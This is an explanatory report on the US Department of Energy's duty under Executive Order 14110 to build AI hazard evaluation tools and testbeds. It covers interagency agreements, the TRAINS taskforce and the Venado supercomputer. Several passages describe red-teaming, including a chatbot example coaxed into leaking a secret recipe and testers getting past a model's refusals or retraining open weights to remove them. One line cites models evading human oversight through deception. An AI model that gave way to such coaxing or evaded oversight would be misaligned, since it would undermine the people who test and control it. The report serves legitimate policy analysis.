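# The US Department of Energy's duty to build AI model evaluation tools and testbeds under Executive Order 14110

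## What the order required of the Department of Energy

*Executive Order 14110* instructed US federal agencies on the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Section 4.1(b) required the Secretary of Energy to plan and, as far as law and funding allowed, build tools and test facilities that show whether an AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can produce nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure hazards. The Secretary also had to develop measures to reduce those hazards.

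### Why a weapons and science department

Energy is only part of DOE's work. Congress appropriated $49.1 billion to the department for fiscal year 2026, of which $25.4 billion went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026). Congress established NNSA in 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency within DOE. NNSA lists its jobs as maintaining the nuclear stockpile, reducing the global danger from weapons of mass destruction, supplying the Navy with nuclear propulsion and responding to nuclear and radiological emergencies. Most of DOE's other money pays for basic science, energy research and the clean-up of old nuclear sites. The Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER), which received $190 million for 2026, leads the federal response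 when an attack or a breakdown threatens energy supplies.

The technical work happens in 17 national laboratories. Contractors run most of them with federal money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), this arrangement is meant for research that neither the government nor private firms can do effectively alone. DOE's Office of Science oversees ten of the laboratories, and NNSA oversees the weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Los Alamos began as a site of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. In 1946 Congress settled a dispute over military or civilian control by transferring the whole complex to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024).

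DOE officials used that history when they asked for a leading role in AI. Seven weeks before Biden signed the order, Deputy Secretary David Turk told a Senate committee that companies could not fully know the relevant threats, because the intelligence agencies and the national security establishment hold much of the information (*Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, 2023). DOE has nuclear weapons and its own intelligence office, but it is a civilian agency that works with universities and firms every day. Turk added that the department was already studying how AI might shorten the time a country needs to develop a nuclear weapon. Nextgov headlined its report on the hearing *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023). In December, Helena Fu, director of DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, made much the same case to a House committee (*Testimony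 of Helena Fu*, 2023). She cited DOE's more than 70,000 laboratory staff, its four of the world's ten fastest publicly benchmarked supercomputers and its responsibility for the electricity grid.

Both witnesses were speaking for their own department to the people who help set its budget, and some of their points are stronger than others. AI companies also have big computers and able staff, but they aren't free to work with classified weapons information. Without that information, a tester often cannot tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. The argument seems weaker for chemistry and biology, where universities, companies and other agencies have much of the expertise.

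### Testbeds, evaluations, uplift and guardrails

The order defines a testbed as any facility or mechanism set up for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" so that people can judge how well a tool or technology works. A secure computing environment with a fixed set of tests would qualify, since a testbed need not be a building. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes a later example, the Mjölnir testbed, where staff evaluate AI models that support energy operations and grid management. The requirements for transparency and replicability are hard to apply to classified work, since an outsider cannot repeat a test whose questions are secret. Other testers with clearances would presumably have to repeat it, though the order does not specify this.

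The order does not define *model evaluation*. The term ordinarily means a structured test of what a model can do or will output. For example, an evaluator might ask a language model 200 questions about bicycle repair and grade the replies against a mechanic's answer key.

The order defines AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often with the developer and under controlled conditions. Red-teamers act as adversaries. For example, if a restaurant's chatbot is supposed to keep a sauce recipe secret, a red-teamer may ask for the recipe as a poem or claim to be the chef.

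*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would have had anyway. Suppose 8 of 20 beginners succeed at baking sourdough with an internet connection, and 11 of another 20 succeed with the same connection and a chatbot. The measured uplift is 15 percentage points, although with groups this small the gap could easily be luck.

The tests in section 4.1(b) concern a model's ability to generate hazardous *outputs*, and the section does not use the word "uplift." Uplift is a different measurement, of how much a model adds to the danger. A model may produce a hazardous output but almost no uplift if it repeats a dangerous fact found in any university library. Another may help a novice a great deal by correcting mistakes, without ever giving an alarming answer. DOE could therefore have satisfied the wording with tools that flag outputs and still not have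 known how much uplift a model provides.

Uplift comes closer to the surface in the definition of a *dual-use foundation model*. Such a model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (finding patterns in data that nobody has labeled), has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety, or would do so after easy modification. The order gives three examples:

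- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model still counts if its developer ships it with technical safeguards. That makes sense if one expects some users to get around them.

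Section 4.1(b) applies to "AI models" in general, so a small specialist model trained on biological data could be far below the size in the definition and still fall within DOE's duty. The drafters evidently considered such models in section 4.2(b), which set the interim threshold for reporting a model to the government at 10^26 computing operations in training, but at only 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences.

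A *guardrail* is a measure in or around a model that reduces harmful outputs. A museum with a chatbot for children might add a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to catch questions about horror films and return a polite refusal. If the classifier is too strict, it will also block questions about mummies.

### Section 4.1(b), clause by clause

The paragraph is five sentences long and runs across pages 75196 and 75197 of the official printing, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

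The Secretary of Energy had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to "develop and, to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations, implement a plan" for DOE's evaluation tools and testbeds. The deadline precedes both verbs, so it could be read strictly to require that implementation be under way by then as well. But a president cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and section 13(b) repeats that limit for the whole order. The order also set no date by which any tool had to be finished. A Secretary who had completed a plan but had no funds to carry it out would therefore have met the deadline, even if nobody had built anything. The White House claimed that month that agencies had completed their 270-day tasks, which could be true even if DOE had only an unfunded plan.

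The order did not require the Secretary of Energy to publish the plan or send it to anyone, though it imposed such duties elsewhere. Section 5.2(g)(i) required DOE to issue a public report on AI and the electric grid, and section 4.4(a)(i) required the Secretary of Homeland Security to submit a report on CBRN misuse to the President. Under section 13(c), the order created no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

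The Secretary of Energy was to work with the heads of other Sector Risk Management Agencies, choosing which ones to involve. These are the federal agencies responsible for particular sectors of critical infrastructure, as DOE is for energy.

The order directed DOE twice to use existing solutions, first "where possible" and again at the end of the same paragraph without those words. DOE was to borrow or adapt tools from companies, universities and its own laboratories before writing new ones. An off-the-shelf test could therefore count toward the duty if it met the other requirements.

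The hardest of those requirements was probably that the tools and testbeds be able to assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", meaning models somewhat better than any in existence. The order does not define "near-term". If the best current model scores 95 on a test of 100 questions, its successor can gain at most five points, however much more capable it is. A test that meets the requirement therefore has to include tasks that present models fail. Existing solutions will often lack such tasks because they were designed to distinguish between present models.

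The order required DOE to develop, "at a minimum", tools to evaluate nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure and energy-security threats or hazards. Nonproliferation is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and the means to make them, so a model could fail a nonproliferation test by helping someone evade controls on sensitive equipment, even if it revealed nothing about weapon design. Unlike the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, the list does not name radiological weapons or evasion of human control through deception, and it covers cyberattacks only as threats to infrastructure or energy security. DOE was free to go further, but it could have met the minimum without testing for deception.

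The order required DOE to do this work solely to guard against the threats. Good tests for dangerous knowledge are themselves dangerous because their answer keys have to be correct. The restriction mattered more at DOE than it would have at most agencies. Fu told the House committee that NNSA laboratories were already using AI to speed up the analysis of materials for weapons. The clause barred DOE from using its section 4.1(b) tools for that kind of work.

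**Guardrails.** The same sentence required the Secretary to "develop model guardrails that reduce such risks". The duty was only to develop them, and section 4.1(b) gave DOE no power to make companies install them. It also set no target for how much the guardrails should reduce the risks. DOE's description of its progress changed slightly in late 2023. In September, Turk said NNSA was working with industry to analyze model outputs and "to develop safeguards". In December, Fu used a nearly identical sentence in testimony but described the analysis as informing "potential future development of mitigations". The change may be only a cautious edit, but it suggests that the guardrails were still some way off six weeks after the order.

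The Secretary of Energy was to consult, "as appropriate", private AI laboratories, academia, civil society and third-party evaluators (outside organizations that test models). Section 4.2(a) allowed the Department of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their own red-teaming, but section 4.1(b) gave DOE no right to obtain a model and test it. DOE therefore needed a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

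### DOE's supporting roles

Several other paragraphs of the order involved DOE in work similar to that required by section 4.1(b), so it is easy to mistake the results of one duty for those of another.

The most similar provision is section 4.1(a)(ii)(B), which had the same 270-day deadline. It gave the lead to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. NIST was to coordinate with DOE and the National Science Foundation to help make testing environments "such as testbeds" available. These environments were to serve purposes beyond hazard testing, including work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data without exposing it.

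Section 4.3(a)(i) required agencies responsible for an infrastructure sector to give the Secretary of Homeland Security an assessment, within 90 days and at least once a year after that, of how deploying AI might make the sector's systems more vulnerable to failure or attack. For DOE, the risk to assess was a utility running its grid with a faulty AI tool. The infrastructure tests in section 4.1(b) instead evaluate what harmful material a model can generate.

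Section 4.4(a)(i) put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge of a 180-day study of CBRN misuse, in consultation with the Secretary of Energy and the White House science office. The Department of Energy's *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023), posted a day after the signing, reversed these roles and said that DOE and the science office would evaluate the danger "in consultation with" Homeland Security. The post correctly lists section 4.1(b) among the initiatives that DOE would lead. The findings of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill, also identify section 4.1(b) as the source of the Secretary of Energy's task to lead the development of testbeds.

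The most confusing overlap is in section 5.2(g)(iv), which gave DOE 180 days to take steps to expand partnerships that would use its computers and "AI testbeds" to *build* foundation models for science, energy and national security. That deadline fell three months before the plan for testbeds was due, so the drafters must have assumed that DOE already had facilities it called AI testbeds. The department still uses the term loosely. *What is Super Intelligence?*, a DOE web page on its current AI work, describes testbeds as places where developers can try out new tools, hardware and algorithms. A laboratory can have a testbed of that sort without being able to tell whether a model gives hazardous answers about chemistry.

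### A checklist

The table lists what would count as evidence of compliance with each part of section 4.1(b). Some of that evidence would be classified, especially for the nuclear tools, so a gap in the public record is weaker evidence of failure for those tools than for a duty such as consultation.

| Requirement | Evidence that would show it done |
|---|---|
| A plan by 26 July 2024 | The plan itself, or a dated record that the Secretary had approved one |
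| Implementation, within law and appropriations | Money, staff or contracts assigned to the plan, or a statement of what DOE could not fund |
| Coordination with other sector agencies, as the Secretary saw fit | A record of which agencies took part and what each contributed |
| Use of existing solutions | A list of the tools DOE adopted or adapted, with reasons for any it built from scratch |
| Testbeds | A working facility in which a second team has repeated a test and got the same result |
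| Room for near-term capabilities | Scores that leave current models well short of the maximum, and harder tasks in reserve |
| Tools for all six hazards | At least one working tool for each, with results from an identified model or an unclassified summary of them |
| Protective purpose only | Written rules on who may use the tools and hold the test material, and checks that people follow them |
| Guardrails | A working measure, with rates of harmful output before and after and a count of harmless requests it blocks |
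| Consultation, as appropriate | Agreements, meetings or joint tests with companies, academics, civil society groups and outside evaluators |

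## Planning the work and dividing it among agencies

DOE gave the job of coordinating its work under the order to a new Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, which the order also required. The department opened the office in December 2023 and put Helena Fu in charge, according to the science policy news service FYI. Fu was also DOE's chief AI officer. The plan for testbeds and evaluation tools was due a little over seven months after the office opened.

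### The plan

No public copy of that plan is known. DOE may have posted one somewhere on its website, though it was not required to. A plan for testing models on nuclear weapons questions would probably have included classified parts.

The nearest substitutes for a plan are a set of slides and a web page. DOE prepared the slides, *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), for a scientific advisory committee two months after the deadline. One slide sums up DOE's work under the order, including "making testbeds available" and testing models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. None of its five links leads to a plan. The testbeds link goes to the web page, *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*.

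On that page DOE says seven of its laboratories have dedicated AI testbeds, and it borrows wording from the order's definition of a testbed. It also reports that laboratory teams use testbeds to red-team AI models, but most of the page is about computer hardware. A useful plan would pair each of the six hazards in section 4.1(b) with a tool, a laboratory, a date and a cost. The page doesn't do this, and it doesn't mention guardrails. Without the plan, outsiders cannot tell whether DOE looked for existing tools before building new ones, as the order required, or what it meant to do about a hazard it had no tool for.

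### What the White House claimed

On 26 July 2024, the day of the deadline, the White House announced that agencies had "reported that they completed all of the 270-day actions" on schedule. It said that DOE had "developed and expanded" AI testbeds and model evaluation tools, and was using the testbeds to evaluate models for risks to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security, and to explore new AI hardware and software. The DOE entry included nothing about guardrails or a plan, although a plan was the only thing that section 4.1(b) clearly required by that day.

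"Developed and expanded" is also a loose phrase. DOE says it had been building computing testbeds for decades, so adding a few processors to an old one would count as expansion. Axios shortened the item to an expansion of "testbeds for AI hardware and software" and left out the hazard tests.

On 30 October, the White House announced that agencies had completed all of the more than one hundred actions due in the order's first year, and that DOE had "already used" its testbeds and tools "to test models' risk to nuclear security". This claim is more useful than the July one because it describes something DOE had done with the tools.

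Fu's accounts support it. That September, she told senators that NNSA was red-teaming open-source and proprietary models, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-404*. NNSA had paired data scientists with radiological and nuclear experts to compare the models' capabilities. In her written testimony, Fu said that DOE was also evaluating the potential for people to misuse AI for chemical and biological threats. She did not name the models or give results.

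All of these statements come from DOE or from the White House, which relied on what agencies told it. The White House also had a motive to call the work finished. Axios pointed out that a Trump administration would find it much harder to repeal the order if agencies had already completed most of its tasks.

The statements are still fair evidence that NNSA had tested some models for nuclear risk by the autumn of 2024, because an official who invented such tests before a Senate committee would be taking a large personal risk. The evidence is thinner for chemistry and biology, where Fu described evaluations in progress but gave no details, and there is none for guardrails. On its current AI page, the Department of Energy still describes itself as "building" testbeds and "developing" adversarial testing for these hazards. That may only mean that the work continues, but it is a reason not to assume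 that "developed" means "finished".

### Whether anyone checked

There is no known outside audit of the section 4.1(b) work. The closest thing is a spreadsheet that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and two other Stanford groups used to track the order's requirements. The researchers marked a requirement as implemented only if they found enough public evidence apart from the White House's fact sheets. The row for section 4.1(b) includes the deadline, but all three status columns are blank. The blanks do not show that DOE failed to do the work, because the researchers last updated the statuses on 18 June 2024, more than five weeks before the plan was due. They discontinued the tracker after Trump revoked the order.

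Their earlier rounds give some idea of what a White House claim of completion was worth. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* contains two such checks:

- Of 21 requirements that were due within 90 days and that the White House called complete, the researchers could confirm 11.
- Of 69 that were due within 180 days, they could confirm 49.

The researchers could not confirm about half of the early claims and three in ten of the later ones. But in the 90-day round, Stanford HAI (2024) found that eight of the ten unconfirmed requirements were in progress. There is no 270-day round. If there had been one, the researchers would have struggled to mark section 4.1(b) as implemented without a published plan, however much DOE had done.

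The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has better access to agencies than a university does. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GAO staff examined agency documents and interviewed officials about 13 of the order's requirements, and found all 13 fully implemented. But GAO had chosen requirements on AI management and hiring that were due by the end of March 2024, and none of them applied to DOE. A similar audit could have settled whether DOE had a plan by July, because GAO staff could have asked to see it.

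The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) is an audit of AI in the department's intelligence activities, done under a separate intelligence law. A year later, the inspector general warned that DOE had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity and needed clearer lines of authority, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The warning was not about the testbeds, but unclear authority would presumably also hamper a testing program spread over many laboratories.

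### The memorandum between DOE and Commerce

The Department of Energy's six-page *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Department of Commerce sets out the division of labor and is public, though the plan is not. The agreement covers Energy's NNSA and Commerce's NIST. Commerce had recently set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models, and the institute was to do much of Commerce's share of the work.

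Geraldine Richmond, DOE's under secretary for science and innovation, signed the memorandum of understanding on 22 July 2024, four days before the plan was due. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, signed on 22 August, so the agreement was not yet in effect when the White House declared the 270-day work complete. The two departments intended to announce it within 30 days, but the announcement, the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), came ten weeks later.

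The memorandum's background section refers to NIST's own duty to help make testbeds available and to the order's paragraphs on privacy, but Section 4.1(b) does not appear in the text. The memorandum therefore wasn't the plan that the order required, although it settled some of the same matters. It divided the evaluations as follows.

| Hazard | Unclassified evaluations | Classified evaluations |
|---|---|---|
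| Nuclear and radiological | DOE leads | DOE leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads, and DOE also performs them | DOE performs them, with no lead specified |
| Cyber, autonomy and loss of control | Commerce leads | No agency specified |
| Critical infrastructure and energy security | No agency specified | No agency specified |

Commerce's and DOE's roles overlap in chemistry and biology. If Commerce leads the unclassified tests and DOE performs some too, it isn't clear whether DOE must follow Commerce's methods or may use its own.

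The last row is stranger because the order had required DOE to build tools for both hazards, yet the memorandum gives DOE no lead role there. Commerce could perhaps claim the unclassified part, because Commerce's list of subjects is open-ended and includes effects on national security and public safety.

**Access to models.** Commerce leads the negotiations with AI companies for both departments. This is convenient for the companies, which each have one counterpart, but it makes DOE depend on another department for access to models, which is what it needs most. On 29 August 2024, a week after Locascio signed, NIST (2024) announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements set up a framework for the AI Safety Institute to receive major new models from each company before and after release. They were between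 the institute and the companies, so any access for DOE would have to come through Commerce.

DOE agreed to share information about its testbeds, including its supercomputers and, for people with clearances, classified testbeds in the cloud. It also promised its "best effort within existing processes" to accommodate Commerce's requests to use them. This does not guarantee Commerce any computing time, because DOE could keep its promise and still turn Commerce away if, for example, scientists had already booked a machine for the month.

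DOE agreed to "read in", or formally brief, Commerce staff on the outcomes of classified evaluations "as necessary and appropriate", but only if they had a clearance and a need to know. Both departments also agreed to share red-teaming techniques and outcomes "as appropriate".

Commerce was also to connect DOE with foreign governments and third-party evaluators, which would have helped with the consultation that section 4.1(b) required. The memorandum's general purposes include research on ways to reduce risk, but neither department took on building guardrails for models.

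The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and commits no money. Each department pays its own costs, and either can leave on 30 days' notice. The memorandum expires on 22 August 2029, five years after the last signature, unless the departments renew it. They signed it under their own statutes, which affects whether it remained in effect after the order ended.

Because there was so little to enforce, much depended on the two coordinators, Fu for DOE and Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's director, for Commerce. The departments expected them to meet at least once a year and possibly much more often. Three weeks after the memorandum took effect, Fu told senators that DOE "hope[d] to bring" NNSA's red-teaming to the institute, so DOE and the institute were apparently not yet working on it together.

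### TRAINS

An agreement between two departments left out others with an interest in the tests, such as the Department of Defense. In October 2024 Biden issued the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, a national security memorandum that gave DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, another task due within 120 days. The White House described the memorandum as a charter for the AI Safety Institute, which it put at the center of the government's testing of advanced models.

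The institute set up an interagency taskforce the following month, on 20 November. It is called TRAINS, for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, and the institute chairs it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the other initial members were:

- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency;
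- DOE and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health, part of the Department of Health and Human Services.

DOE's version of the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), lists the ten laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. They include all three of DOE's nuclear weapons design laboratories (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) and several that mainly do civilian science.

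The members were to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks together. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and a shared one would keep two agencies from reaching different verdicts merely because they had asked different questions. The members were also to conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Their subjects included critical infrastructure, which the DOE–Commerce memorandum had left without a lead, and conventional military capabilities, which neither that memorandum nor section 4.1(b) mentions. The announcement did not assign subjects to members or give a budget.

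TRAINS is also the best public evidence of the coordination that section 4.1(b) required between DOE and the other agencies responsible for infrastructure sectors. Stanford HAI counted eight such agencies besides DOE. Three of them (Defense, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services) were on the taskforce from the start. Agriculture, Transportation, the Treasury, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency were not, so the departments responsible for railways and banks were absent when the taskforce began work on threats to infrastructure. The order allowed this because it let the Secretary of Energy decide which agencies to involve.

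NIST said in May 2026 that the group had grown to more than ten agencies and was chaired by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI Safety Institute's name since June 2025. The number of members is little indication of how many models they have tested together.

### One lead agency or several

With a single lead agency, a developer would sign one agreement with one office, and Congress would know which agency to hold responsible if a dangerous model passed evaluation. A single lead would also reduce the risk of duplicated work. At the U.S. Senate hearing in September 2024, the committee's chairman, Joe Manchin, warned against DOE and the National Science Foundation building the same thing. DOE and NIST could easily do the same.

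Neither NIST nor DOE could lead every test well. Much of what a tester needs to know about nuclear weapons is Restricted Data, meaning information classified under the Atomic Energy Act, and DOE has the people who work with it. NIST would have to hire those people away or send the nuclear questions back to them. If DOE led every test, it would have to cover cyberattacks and loss of human control, where it has a weaker claim to special expertise. Developers would also have to give all their unreleased models to a department that makes nuclear weapons, and some of their employees might object.

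Dividing the tests by hazard gives them to people who can grade the answers, but some hazards fall under more than one agency. For example, a model might help someone attack the control system of a nuclear power plant. Under the memorandum, Commerce would lead the unclassified cyber tests and DOE the nuclear ones, but no agency would clearly lead on the plant as infrastructure. Each agency could reasonably assume that another had covered the case.

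DOE and Commerce chose a middle course, with Commerce as the main point of contact for developers and the specialists supporting it. This was probably the best arrangement available to them. It relies on each department passing models, methods and results to the other quickly, but the memorandum sets neither deadlines for these exchanges nor a procedure for settling disputes.

### One model's path through the system

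In a hypothetical case where this could go wrong, a company has finished a model called Heron, plans to release it in four weeks, and offers the AI Safety Institute early access.

The institute's agreement with the company covers only the institute's staff, but the nuclear tests need people from a DOE laboratory. Most of those people work for a contractor, so the company's lawyers want new confidentiality terms. Commerce negotiates them on DOE's behalf, as the memorandum provides, and reaches agreement in nine days. Neither department could have forced the company to agree, so a refusal would have ended the nuclear tests.

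Nineteen days remain. The laboratory can send its unclassified questions over the internet to Heron on the company's servers. Sending its classified questions there would disclose them, so the laboratory needs a copy of Heron on a classified computer. To provide one, the company has to hand over the model's weights, the file of numbers that defines the model. Anyone who stole that file could run Heron themselves. The company hesitates, then agrees, and installation takes another week.

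With twelve days left, the testers have a different problem. The institute's best red-teamer has spent two weeks learning how to get past Heron's refusals, but she has no security clearance. She writes instructions for the laboratory's weapons experts, who have clearances but first used Heron yesterday. When Heron refuses a question, they cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or whether they asked badly. The red-teamer might be able to tell immediately, but she is not allowed to see the transcript. The laboratory could easily mistake refusals for a lack of dangerous knowledge and report that Heron is harmless.

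Suppose the experts succeed, and Heron correctly answers a question that no public chatbot should be able to answer. That finding is classified, because confirming that the answer is correct would reveal the information itself. DOE briefs two people at Commerce who have the right clearances, but they cannot share the details with the company's engineers, who have no clearances. The company learns only that Heron's performance on nuclear questions is worrying and that the government would like the company to wait.

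The engineers ask what the question was and how often Heron got it right. Nobody is allowed to tell them, so they cannot reproduce the problem or check that they have fixed it. The company must either delay a valuable product because of a warning it can't examine or release it on schedule. Neither section 4.1(b) nor the memorandum gives the government power to stop the release.

Most of these failures have routine remedies that the agencies could arrange before any company makes an offer. Commerce could include the laboratories' testers in its access agreements from the start. The government could sponsor clearances for a few of the institute's red-teamers and a few engineers at each large developer. DOE and developers could agree in advance on a scale of unclassified warnings, including one that means "do not release". A TRAINS exercise would be a sensible place to rehearse these arrangements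 with a model that is already public. The classified copy of the model is harder to arrange, because it requires a secure computer that is powerful enough to run it and available when the test is needed.

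## Setting up the testbeds: computers, classified access and tests with room to grow

DOE had computers it called AI testbeds long before the order, but many exist to test new chips. To test a model for hazards, a laboratory needs a copy of the model or permission to use it, questions the model hasn't seen, and people who can grade the answers.

### DOE's existing testbeds

The Department of Energy (DOE) says the testbeds at the seven laboratories range from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes, or linked computers. Some are for open science, and others are for classified data or for controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts although it is not secret. In principle, DOE could run questions about weapon design on one machine and questions from a chemistry textbook on another.

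Much of the inventory consists of unusual processors. Cerebras makes the world's largest processor, designed to speed up model training. Groq designs chips that run trained models quickly, and SambaNova's systems handle both training and running models. Intel's Loihi and SpiNNcloud's SpiNNaker are neuromorphic chips, which imitate the behavior of neurons, and DOE is studying how much energy such chips might save. In all these cases DOE is testing the chip, and though a language model may run on it, the model serves only as a test workload.

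Argonne National Laboratory's AI testbed includes machines from five companies, according to *Argonne's AI Testbed gives researchers access to cutting-edge AI systems for science*. The ALCF, Argonne's computing facility, added another SambaNova system in 2024. Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists four kinds of Argonne machine among the resources outside researchers can apply to use. However, machines shared by many outsiders are poorly suited to questions about weapons.

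Sandia has a testbed called Kingfisher, with four Cerebras machines installed and four more planned. NNSA paid for it under a strategy for using AI in nuclear deterrence, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia deploys cutting-edge Cerebras CS-3 testbed for AI workloads*. It is meant for developing large models on secure data from the three weapons laboratories. Kingfisher is therefore a national security testbed for building the government's own models, not for evaluating other developers' models.

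Sandia is also testing chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli startup. The chips passed a set of general supercomputing tests in May 2026, according to Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers*. Sandia was to decide in the autumn whether to try them on problems closer to its nuclear work. This is a good use of a testbed, but it doesn't assess whether AI models are dangerous.

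Red-teaming takes place on other machines in the inventory, apparently the large systems with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most developers run their models. DOE says it uses its testbeds this way because they are neutral ground that can hold sensitive data and because the GPU systems can handle big computations. It also says it works with other agencies on tests for risks including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. But DOE doesn't identify the machines or the models, so outsiders can't tell how many of the seven laboratories can test a model for hazards.

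The hardware work predates the order. DOE has partnered with Cerebras since the company released its first AI system in 2019. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and Kingfisher are newer than the order, but neither began as a place to evaluate models. The red-teaming is harder to date. Turk's testimony shows that NNSA was already analyzing model outputs with industry in September 2023, but not that it was using a testbed.

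The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), published in October 2025, two years after the order, again counts seven facilities with dedicated AI testbeds. It names NNSA's Nuclear Security Platform among DOE's secure and controlled environments for AI, but describes the whole group as supporting hardware development, reliability testing and applications. Fifteen months after the plan for section 4.1(b) was due, the strategy says that DOE "is establishing" dedicated, secure environments for validating models. Researchers are to compete for access on scientific merit. This is a fair way to share a scientific instrument, but review by a panel takes too long for an evaluator who has four weeks before a model's release.

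### Venado

Venado has 2,560 Nvidia "superchips" that each combine an ordinary processor with a GPU. On 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump revoked the order, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on the machine. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI would install the models with Microsoft, and scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the resulting system, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) describes the deal as part of OpenAI's effort to work with the Trump administration.

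The model arrived in May. Joshua Keating visited Los Alamos the following January for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* and reported that OpenAI brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the internet. Scientists use the model from their desktop computers, much as anyone else uses a chatbot.

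On 28 August 2025, NNSA (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's models on a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. NNSA said only that Venado had moved to the network "earlier this year", while Vox put the move in August. Either way, OpenAI and Los Alamos went from a public agreement to a working system in no more than seven months. This showed DOE that a developer would put its model weights, its most valuable file, on a classified computer, which is probably the most useful thing about Venado for anyone who wants to evaluate models.

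But Venado is mainly for research. NNSA said that scientists would use it to study how plutonium ages, among other national security problems, and Vox reported that the move allowed them to use the model for weapons research. A scientist who asks o3 about plutonium wants a correct answer, while an evaluator may hope for a wrong one, because a correct answer could mean that the model would help someone else build a weapon.

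The two jobs also produce different records. The scientist can stop once the answer is good enough to use, while the evaluator has to put the same questions to several models under the same conditions, count refusals separately from mistakes, and measure uplift. Even if weapons designers used o3 for a year, DOE would learn very little from their use about how much the model helps a beginner.

Some of the laboratory's work with OpenAI comes closer to evaluation. Los Alamos had assessed the reasoning of o1, an earlier model, before the Venado agreement. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) describes a separate year-long project on how bioscience researchers can use AI safely. NNSA also lists "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats" among the uses for Venado, but didn't explain what that would involve.

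Evaluators would have to compete for time on Venado. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised how quickly people had come to depend on the model. The move to the secure network cut off several unclassified research projects. In July 2026, NNSA (2026) announced plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. Vox reported that one would be for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

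### Where to run the model

A laboratory that wants to evaluate a model can download the weights if they are public, persuade the developer to bring them to the laboratory, or query the model on the developer's computers.

**Open weights on a laboratory machine.** Anyone can download an open-weight model, so DOE needs nobody's permission to test one. It can copy the file to a classified computer, and another team can repeat the test on the same version years later. The laboratory can also retrain the model to stop refusing questions. That would help with the problem in the Heron example, where the testers couldn't tell a refusal from ignorance. The retrained copy may be more dangerous than the original, so the laboratory has to guard it. The main drawback is that a company may keep its best model closed, and DOE would learn little about that model by testing a different one.

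A laboratory can run a closed-weight model inside a classified system, as Los Alamos did with o3. Testers can then ask classified questions without disclosing them to the developer, and they can hold the version fixed. But they may not be free to retrain the model or remove its safeguards unless the contract allows it. The copy also starts to go out of date as soon as it arrives. The briefcases reached Los Alamos about four months after the announcement, and a developer may well have a better model by then.

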